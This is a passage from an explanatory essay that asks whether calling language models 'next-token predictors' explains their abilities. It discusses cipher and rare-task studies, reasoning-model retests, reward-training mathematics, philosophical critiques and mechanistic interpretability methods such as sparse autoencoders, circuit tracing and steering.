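The first factor on the right is how well the input fits a candidate answer, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. If a model could decode a cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. But models are rarely perfect at anything. Suppose a coded sentence decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the model's imperfect decoding makes the coded word fit "code" only nine times as well as "come". If "come" is 50 times as likely as "code" in that sentence, the product is larger for "come", by 50 to 9, and the model gets the word wrong. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model will behave much as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does so.

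Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text, are 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, which is a natural choice for explaining the idea. The researchers encoded 100 ordinary sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Every prompt stated the shift and included an example. The same procedure works for all 25 shifts, so we would expect a person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 to undo a shift of 2 as well.

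GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other rare shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. Both models could spell almost perfectly, so their errors probably did not come from processing text as tokens rather than letters. Frequency does not explain everything, because GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4.

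The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and changed the hidden sentences. They made a second set by using another language model to swap in unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. As the argument from Bayes' rule implies, when a sentence contained one odd word, GPT-4 tended to replace it with a likelier one, so a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it once answered with the start of "To be or not to be".

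Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common task | Accuracy | Comparison task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

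The calculation in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often in ordinary text. The sorting tasks provide a useful check because only one of the two reversals is rare in text. Alphabetical order is mentioned in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. Of the two reversals, GPT-4 struggled only with reverse alphabetical order.

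These accuracies are out of date, as they come from two 2023 models that mostly had to answer without working through the problem in steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. A higher score on a rare task does not refute that claim, but equal performance on common and rare tasks would count against it if both were hard enough to produce errors.

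### The retest on a reasoning model

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, with reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. This made it a natural model to retest. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a preview version on a selection of the earlier tasks. It did much better than the older models, especially on rare tasks. On the original tests, it scored about equally on the common and rare versions, which at first suggested that how common a task was no longer affected performance.

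However, o1 scored so high that any difference would have been hard to see. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but did worse with 12 when the sentence was unlikely. The probability of the answer still had a large effect on shift cipher accuracy, which ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

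OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for second letters. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, both versions took almost the same number of tokens. Still, token counts can show an effect of training text after accuracy has reached its ceiling, so they are more useful than accuracy for stronger models.

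### Extrapolation that the context directs

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose a middle position, context-directed extrapolation, in which a model extends regularities from its training data and the prompt determines which ones. If the task closely resembles the training data, the output looks like parroting. If the regularities extend well to a new case, the output looks like advanced reasoning. If the prompt doesn't select the relevant regularities, or the training data never contained them, the model produces fluent falsehoods.

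Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues first cite a model that is given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answers 12, because the examples show that the task is to add the numbers and then add one more. They take this to refute the view that models merely produce the most likely next token, since "8 + 3 =" is almost always followed by 11. But the example only rules out a predictor that looks at just the last few symbols. In Shanahan's version of the view, the model predicts from the whole prompt, and 12 is the most likely continuation after those two examples. The "cruck" example fails to refute his version for the same reason.

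They are more persuasive about how new abilities can depend on training data. Models can learn from a few examples in the prompt to label film reviews "Foo" and "Bar" instead of positive and negative. They can also continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, which they cannot have memorised, but less reliably when the tokens were rare in training. A procedure that works on any token in principle still works better on familiar ones, much as GPT-4's decoding did.

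Using a scale from educational psychology, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also argue that models can classify, compare and explain, but cannot apply what they have learned to new material unless someone has pointed out the relevant generalisation. They cite, among other evidence, a test in which GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. It solved about 36% of the problems, compared with 78% for people without special training. When researchers replaced phrases such as "blue block" with unrelated words but kept the structure of the problems, GPT-4 solved none without an example and 2% with one. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues add that similar weaknesses persisted in o1 and DeepSeek-R1, another early reasoning model.

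The 2026 results in mathematics show that this limit no longer holds. To prove a theorem that had been open for decades, a model has to apply what it has learned to a problem nobody had known how to solve. It could not have recalled the proof, because none existed. Perhaps the model extrapolated from thousands of existing proofs, but if so, extrapolation includes the ability that was supposed to lie beyond it.

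This flexibility weakens the proposal. If we judge whether the training data contained suitable regularities by whether the model succeeds, the account fits every result and is not stringent in Kitcher's sense. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often each cipher occurs in web text, independently of how well GPT-4 decoded it. For research mathematics, it is hard to say what to count.

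### What the objective predicts and what it leaves open

The training objective explains a good deal. Together with the nature of internet text, it lets one predict that a model will be better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, that it will tend to correct odd but accurate wording, and that its performance will depend on how the user phrases a request. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a person who had learned some cryptography would not have guessed the contrast between shifts of 2 and 3. Predicting unfamiliar failures is a demanding test of an explanation, and this one did well.

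The next-token objective does not explain why models that share it differ. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both learned to predict internet text, but on a shift of 1 they scored 0% and 82% respectively. The difference may come from size, data or later training. Shanahan also describes the success of large models as somewhat surprising, including the sudden improvements that came with scale and the range of tasks that prediction turned out to cover. People who treat prediction as a form of compression hope to derive more from the objective, but they need a general theory of learning to do so.

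As with the cash register, knowing the objective doesn't tell us which procedure a model follows. GPT-4's results on ciphers fit a network with separate routines for the few shifts that were common in its training data. They also fit a network with one general routine that uses a table of letter substitutions, but has a reliable table only for common shifts. The two networks could make the same mistakes on McCoy's test but respond quite differently to an intervention on the part that stores the table.

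### After training on rewards

Training on rewards weakens the deflationary view, because after it the model's scores no longer simply estimate how human text continues. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning (2025)* suggests that o1 improved on earlier models probably because it was trained to maximise reward as well as to reduce prediction error. Defenders of the view have responded in different ways.

Shanahan, writing in the early period of human-feedback training, answers that a model trained this way is still a model of human language, only slightly skewed. Suppose that the most likely continuations of "Boris Frump is a", about an imaginary politician, are lavish praise and a crude insult. After raters have favoured neutral answers, the model gives "a well-known politician". The question put to the model is now slightly different: which words that raters would approve of are likely to come next?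 Shanahan adds that this model is equivalent to one trained by ordinary prediction on a larger collection of text, including enough examples of the sort raters like.

That equivalence is easier to accept for politeness than for proofs. For almost any pattern of output, one can imagine a collection of text that would teach a predictor to produce it. For Boris Frump, people could easily write the extra text. But if a program rewards a model for correct answers and the model finds a solution that no human has found, the imagined collection would have to contain that solution already. One could still call the model a predictor, but the habits of human writers would no longer explain why it gives that answer. Much of the explanation would be the reward and the search it guided.

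Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues respond that reasoning training only steers a model more effectively towards regularities it has already learned. They cite findings that models can improve by writing out reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong, which suggests that the text guides the model without being a sound argument. They also report that the performance of instruction-tuned models correlates with that of their base models. The correlation supports the idea that pretraining supplies much of what later training draws on. It is weaker evidence that later training cannot add anything new, especially because the models studied were far less capable than 2026 systems.

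McCoy and colleagues instead widen the theory. In 2023 they guessed that next-word prediction shapes a model more than later training does, because it takes up far more of the training. After testing o1, they wrote that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. Training on reasoning should make o1 good at ciphers and sorting, while the pretraining it probably also had should leave it still affected by probability. They found both. This broader theory fits current models better than the claim that prediction explains enough, but it makes firm forecasts harder. When two kinds of training have opposing effects, a forecaster has to estimate the strength of each before seeing the results, and a list of training objectives does not contain that information.

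## The case that the ranking description explains no particular ability

Critics of the ranking description argue that it cannot explain any particular ability, because it is equally true of models with and without that ability. The description also leaves out the training objective and the statistics of human text, which explain some of what language models do.

### What trained and untrained networks share

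Before training, a network with random weights already ranks every token and emits one. Millière and Buckner note that its first predictions are essentially no better than chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would give the correct token a probability of about 0.00001, so the next-token error would be about 11.5, compared with 0.17 for "boil" in the kettle example. If asked for a couplet, it would produce unrelated word fragments. After training, the same loop with different weights might produce two lines that rhyme. The ranking description fits the network at both stages, so it can't explain the difference.

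In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski and colleagues compare two trained models, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much help with whisking an egg. Both models rank tokens, so ranking doesn't explain why the first is good at one task and bad at the other.

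The first model learned from text about baseball, as defenders of the prediction view can easily point out, but the ranking description leaves this out. Knowing what text the model learned from also doesn't settle how it gets from a question to a pitcher's name. It might have memorised answers to common questions, or it might have stored facts about games and have a general way of searching them by date. The second kind of model would be much better at answering a question that nobody had asked before.

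The ranking description does explain features that all these models share, whether they write good poems or bad ones. Similarly, oxygen helps explain why nothing burns in a vacuum, but not why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't. The same question can get different answers because a program usually samples from the scores. The model can write a correction after a weak first line, but it can't go back and delete the line, because the program appends each token before the model scores the next.

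### Changing functions

Grzankowski and colleagues also ask where this kind of reduction should stop. Someone who says that a model just predicts tokens could go further and say that it just crunches numbers. They think this would go too far because developers adjusted the weights to improve prediction, which makes prediction the purpose of the arithmetic. But developers then adjusted the same weights to make the model answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning the model has acquired these functions too.

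Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the point with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it as a lubricant. The company doesn't seem to have changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better, so they hold that it is still just a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because post-training changes them to suit a new use.

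However, they accept that WD-40 is good at lubricating, so its function, in their historical sense, doesn't determine what it can do. To find out why it loosens a rusty bolt, you would study its chemistry rather than the company's intentions. Similarly, a base model can write working Python before anyone has trained it as a programming assistant. By their criterion it is still only a next-token predictor, but already has an ability that needs explaining. The argument gives a good reason to call a chatbot a question answerer without explaining how it answers questions.

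Post-training affects whether "predictor" is the right word. Downes (2026) reports Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

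The journalist Kelsey Piper makes the same point about chatbots in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper asked the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was president in 1880. It continued the question as part of a longer sentence, inventing details about a president who resigned under fire. Current chatbots answer the question, so Piper concludes that they are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied that they are, because fine-tuning only shifts the predictions and almost all the information is already in the base model.

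The arithmetic of reward training supports part of each position. If training maximises reward minus β times the drift from a reference model, as described earlier, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to answer y. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a correct bug fix earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. Correct fixes then become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to wrong ones. If the reference model produced a correct fix 1% of the time, the ideal new model would do so 99.6% of the time. If the reference model managed it only once in a million attempts, the figure would be about 2%. So the reward determines which answers the model favours, as Piper's view suggests, but the reference model's probabilities still matter. Actual training falls short of this ideal, partly because it can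 reward only answers that the model happens to produce.

Experiments also support both sides. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found, in a simplified, closely controlled setting, that the base model's probabilities strongly affect the outcome. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), models trained on checkable rewards increasingly gave answers that were already likely under their base models. They improved on problems the base model often solved and got worse on those it rarely solved.

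In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a small Llama model stopped improving at school mathematics under next-token training before its accuracy reached a comparison baseline. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that baseline, and the model's answers grew longer. The study suggests that the first gains came from exploiting solutions in the earlier training data, and that later gains went beyond them.

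Piper describes chatbots as machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators would most approve of. That suits a model trained on rewards better than "predictor" does, but it doesn't explain particular abilities either, because two models can both fit the description even though only one of them can find a particular bug.

### Genes and tokens

Grzankowski and colleagues base another argument on the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins later popularised. It holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that this view appealed to people because explaining how organisms are put together seemed to explain everything about them. They think "just next-token prediction" appeals to people for the same reason. A model assembles a paragraph one token at a time, but the paragraph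 also has an organisation that extends over many tokens.

They argue that in biology, a gene can spread by making extra copies of itself even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand such cases, biologists have to follow selection on both the gene and the genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed.

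Language models' output has structure above the level of tokens. Li and colleagues collected 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts. On average, a quarter of the RLHF models' continuations of a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. When asked to compare Python with JavaScript, for example, one model used several of the same phrases in the same order nearly every time and varied the text between them. Base models' continuations had no such shared structure. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared passages act as an implicit blueprint, which makes it easier to keep a long answer coherent. Both kinds of model rank tokens, so the ranking description doesn't account for the difference.

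The comparison with genes is weaker as an account of pretraining. The biological argument relies on conflict between levels, where something good for a gene is bad for the genome. In pretraining, the error for a whole text is simply the sum of the errors for its tokens:

−log P(text) = Σ_t −log P(token_t | earlier tokens)

Reducing the total error on the tokens always makes the whole text more probable, so training cannot favor the tokens at the text's expense, whereas natural selection can favor a selfish gene even when it harms the organism.

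Grzankowski and colleagues also see a formal link between evolution and learning. They describe a learner that picks a response at random and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, much as a successful type becomes more common in a population. But a model in pretraining doesn't have to try tokens out, because the correct one is already in the training text. The slope of the error with respect to each logit is

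∂(error)/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the next word in the kettle example were "sing", a single update would push its logit up with a strength of 0.96, and push "boil" down with a strength of 0.84 and "whistle" down with a strength of 0.11. A learner that happened to try "boil" and failed would have found out nothing about "sing".

Both parts of the analogy fit reward training better, because there the model does try out answers and the reward usually goes to the whole answer. A clumsy sentence can become more probable because it was part of a solution that passed the tests, a little like a harmful gene that spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

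Grzankowski and colleagues' alternative to "just next-token prediction" is less developed. They say that models are also "token network mapping devices", meaning that they learn associations among many tokens. But the baseball model and the baking model both do this, so this description fails the test that they apply to prediction. They treat attention heads, which draw on many earlier tokens at once, as a sign of this richer structure, but an untrained transformer also has attention heads.

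### What follows from "just"

Millière and Buckner illustrate the "Re-description Fallacy" with a piano. Nobody concludes that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. That reasoning would also show that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons. The argument works only with evidence that the kind of system described is inherently incapable of the task.

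A description of how a model works can sometimes show that it lacks an ability. The transformer with no layers that Elhage and colleagues described can use only the current token, so it can't match a closing bracket to an opening one ten tokens earlier. The fact that it "just" looks up which token tends to follow which is a good reason to deny that it has this ability. For networks with many layers, such arguments have a poor record. Critics long argued that neural networks could not systematically recombine familiar parts, as people do when they understand a new sentence. In the SCAN test, networks must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations and lengths that were absent from training. Early networks did badly, but many later transformers scored well or perfectly after researchers changed their design or training data. Millière and Buckner conclude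 that researchers have to study trained models to settle such questions.

They begin from the hypothesis that a language model is a "Blockhead", rather than assuming that the results will favour the models. The name comes from a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Its builders have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it, so it converses like an adult but only looks up answers. Such a machine could give its stored replies token by token, scoring the right token highest each time. The ranking description therefore fits both a lookup table and a general procedure. Showing that a "just" argument is invalid doesn't show that a model has a general procedure, either.

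Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a related complaint in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They argue that people who dismiss language models as "just" something simple, a habit they call "Justaism", often fail to specify which critical capacity the models lack. Once a critic names a capacity, others can test for it. Although they are on the other side of the debate, Grzankowski and colleagues come close to the same mistake when they write that, if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat. Whether a system is dangerous depends on what it can do and what it has access to, and we can't infer either from the label "next-token predictor".

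The charge of fallacy applies to people who use a low-level description to deny an ability, not to someone who accepts that a model can rhyme and says that ranking explains how. "Hammers striking strings" is a reasonable start to explaining harmony. One could add that the strings for C and the G above it vibrate at frequencies in a ratio of nearly 2 to 3, and that people tend to hear simple ratios as harmonious. Without that addition, the description fits a discord equally well.

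### Brains that predict

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself to reduce its errors. On this theory, children learn addition partly because it helps them predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". When they later do a sum, they carry digits and aren't trying to predict anyone's words.

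Training on prediction can likewise produce a procedure that looks nothing like guessing from word frequencies. Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one curve relative to another.

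*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show why imitation might require more than local guesses. A spy in a foreign country has to drive like everyone else. Copying the most common turns isn't enough, because ordinary drivers are going somewhere and rarely enter a dead end in the middle of a journey. To be convincing, the spy should plan a route on a map, although an observer would see only one turn after another. Planning is therefore compatible with producing one token at a time. Determining whether a particular model plans requires evidence about what happens inside it.

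Alexander is right to separate training from the procedure it produces, but training can still leave traces in that procedure, such as GPT-4's difficulty with rare ciphers. A person's training leaves traces too, and Alexander accepts that some differences between human and AI algorithms may matter, attributing them to what each system had to predict.

The parallel with brains is easy to overstate. Alexander calls predictive coding, one theory of how brains learn, a close but inexact analogue of next-token training. A child can change what comes next by turning to look at something or asking a question, whereas the pretraining text stays the same whatever the model predicts. *llm cognition is probably not human like* adds that even if language models resemble the parts of the brain that process language, their cognition as a whole need not be similar. One of Astral Codex Ten's readers rightly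 concludes that the argument removes a bad reason for denying that models are intelligent but does not show that they are.

If predictive coding is true of mammals in general, it is true of mice as well as mathematicians, so it doesn't explain why only mathematicians can do algebra. By the same reasoning, next-token prediction doesn't explain why only some language models can. This case against the ranking description doesn't depend on language models being similar to humans.

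### Which answers to trust

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, start with a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case, gets an unexpected diagnosis, and has to decide whether to trust it. Describing the model as a function from text to probabilities doesn't help the doctor decide, because that description is the same whether the diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous.

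Suppose the doctor avoids the word "understand" and says that the model matches patterns. Only some pattern-matching deserves trust, so the doctor needs a way to identify it. Perhaps the trustworthy kind tracks how the disease's causes, effects and symptoms depend on one another, rather than which words often occur together. Queloz and Beckmann respond that this is the old distinction between understanding and parroting under a new name. They call this the reintroduction argument.

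The model's track record alone, such as a score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, isn't enough to judge whether it will fail on an unusual patient. Two models can both score 95% even if one relies on shortcuts that will fail on such a patient. To check how the model did on similar cases, the doctor would need to know which cases are similar, and that depends on what disease the patient has, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.

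Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor needs to know what inside the model produces its answers, because only something that persists from case to case can justify trusting the model in a new case. They argue that any useful property the doctor looks for will correspond to some philosophical account of understanding. The doctor might check whether the model's answers change correctly when the causes of the disease change, whether they stay correct in new cases, whether answers to related questions fit together, or whether the model has compressed many cases into a rule.

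Track records can justify more trust than this argument suggests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because it had worked for so many patients. The argument is more convincing for rare diseases and unusual combinations of symptoms, where there are few comparable cases.

A deflationist can also accept that some models have sounder procedures than others without saying that they understand. One pocket calculator might add by carrying digits, while another only looks up common sums in a table. An engineer has good reason to trust the first with a sum that nobody has tried. It handles new cases and uses a compact rule, two of the properties on Queloz and Beckmann's list, but most people would not say that it understands arithmetic. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that the deflationist has conceded the debate, because they care about the inferences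 that the concept of understanding supports rather than the word.

An explanation of how a model diagnoses illness has to include whatever separates the two models that score 95%, and the ranking description doesn't. To find the missing part, Queloz and Beckmann propose looking for "sound circuitry", meaning internal states that correspond to the relevant parts of a subject and steps that use that correspondence reliably. They expect a model to contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, so a correct diagnosis would not show that the sound ones had produced it.

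## The case that features and circuits supply the explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think that training builds algorithms into a network's weights, and that people can find these algorithms, write them down and test them by experiment. On this view, a model that diagnoses illness soundly contains different algorithms from one that relies on shortcuts. Researchers have carried out this programme almost completely for a small network that does one kind of sum. For large language models, they have explained particular outputs and parts of some abilities.

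### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require four things of a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network that turns text into probabilities, rather than the larger system that samples tokens and calls tools. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen" is a causal story about why a pen fell off a desk, but it fails this requirement because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect without gaps. A law about expansion isn't enough to explain why Hempel's heated rod got longer, because it leaves out that the atoms vibrated more vigorously and so moved further apart. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that some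 possible observation would count against it.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also predicts the activations at each layer. The second standard rules out an account that gets every sum right by a method the network doesn't use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something to find inside networks because networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. But a model can also succeed for less impressive reasons. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that learned to sort film reviews reliably into favourable and unfavourable ones. It relied partly on the names of actors, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification. The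 argument is therefore stronger when a model succeeds on cases that differ from its training data in many ways.

Even if the algorithms are there, people might not be able to understand them. A network could rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no human could learn. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour or, in its weaker form, most of it. They offer no argument for the conjecture, but think interpretability cannot succeed if even the weaker form is false.

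### A circuit that copies

Elhage and colleagues found an early example of a circuit, the induction head, in a model with only two layers. Suppose a text reads "Mara Quill opened the door. Everyone stared at Mara", and each word is one token. The circuit takes two steps to make "Quill" a likely next token.

1. In the first layer, an attention head at each position gives most of its weight to the position just before. At "Quill", it adds information to the residual stream that marks the preceding token as "Mara".
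2. In the second layer, another head at the second "Mara" gives most of its weight to any position with a matching mark. It finds "Quill", copies it forward and raises its logit.

The name is invented, so the model cannot have memorised it. If the first sentence had been about Mara Finch, the same circuit would have raised the logit of "Finch". The account also explains why the circuit needs two layers, since the second head uses the first head's output.

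The same two philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz, note in an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that the evidence for induction heads in large models is mainly behavioural, in that the models complete repeated sequences as the circuit would. The circuit's two steps don't explain why models repeat rare tokens less reliably.

### Separating the features

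Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in a model's activations. An activation vector that extends far along the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge represents the bridge strongly. Features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with one another, but a vector with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 such directions, and a language model seems to need many more features.

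According to the superposition hypothesis, models solve this problem by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle, so a feature that is active at strength 1 changes the reading along another direction by only about 0.016. If 20 features are active at once, their combined interference is typically about 0.07, which the network's non-linear functions can filter out. With 1,000 active features, it would be about 0.5, and the network could process it as a real signal. Superposition therefore works best if few features are active at once. It is plausible that few are, because features for quantum physics are rarely relevant to a text about the Eiffel Tower.

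Beckmann and Queloz quote a claim that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 directions that are all within two degrees of a right angle to each other. This is impossible, because with that many directions at least one pair must be more than five degrees off. Models have thousands of dimensions, though, so they could still represent many more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a useful working hypothesis that may be false. If true, it explains why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

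To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector x of the model's activations and calculates a much longer list of numbers f_i, none of them negative, from which it rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction for feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x into its longer list.

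Suppose that x has two entries and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If b is zero, it can rebuild x = (2, 0) exactly with f = (2, 0, 0) or f = (3, 1, 1). The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the description with a single active feature. The penalty also introduces a small error. If λ is 0.4, f = (1.8, 0, 0) gives the lowest total of error and penalty, which makes the feature look slightly weaker than it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method also assumes from the start that features are sparse and correspond to directions.

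Researchers then work out what each feature represents by looking at what activates it. Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present.

### Tracing the connections

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. For this, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer does to its input. *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the feed-forward layers of a language model. Features add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much an earlier feature s directly contributes to a later feature t on a given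 prompt:

contribution of s to t = f_s · w_st

Here f_s is how active s is, and w_st is how strongly the output of s feeds into t. An attribution graph shows the input tokens, features and candidate output tokens as points, and these contributions as arrows between them. The full graph has millions of arrows, so researchers keep only a part that preserves most of the computation. "Error" points represent whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. The first graphs took the attention weights as given, so they could show what information a head had moved but not why it had attended to a particular position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain the weights as well.

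Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the method with a medical case that researchers gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver results. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The arrows from the listed symptoms to that answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. They would have run straight to the answer if the model had relied only on which words tend to occur together. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis.

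This explains why the model chose visual disturbances rather than decreased appetite, but the graph covers only one prompt, and the model may diagnose another patient differently. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets other people build such graphs and set features to any value.

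### Removing, swapping and steering

Suppressing a feature or component to see what changes is called ablation. If the output stays the same, the part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have taken over its function. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some attention heads copy a person's name into the output. When researchers suppress one of them, backup heads in later layers compensate.

Researchers can also run a model on two prompts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Suppose that h is a vector from the prompt "two months after April" and h′ is the corresponding vector from "six months after October". They replaced h with

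h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where the columns of R are a few directions that they believed encoded the starting month. This swaps the month and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If they were right, the model should answer "December", two months after October, instead of "June". Swaps of this kind gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time at one point in the network. With twelve possible months, guessing would rarely do so well.

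Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature directly. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This result shows that the feature can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the feature works in ordinary use, because the model never normally reaches such a state.

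### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied all of this reasoning to a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The training data contained only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

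Like a language model, this network scores every possible answer, in this case the numbers from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues found that it does so by turning numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number n becomes the angle w_k n, where w_k = 2πk/113. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 100 becomes 140.2 degrees and 50 becomes 70.1 degrees. These add up to 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37 (150 − 113). The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number changes its angle by a whole number of full turns.

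The computation has four steps. Writing w for any one of the five w_k:

1. The embedding table turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
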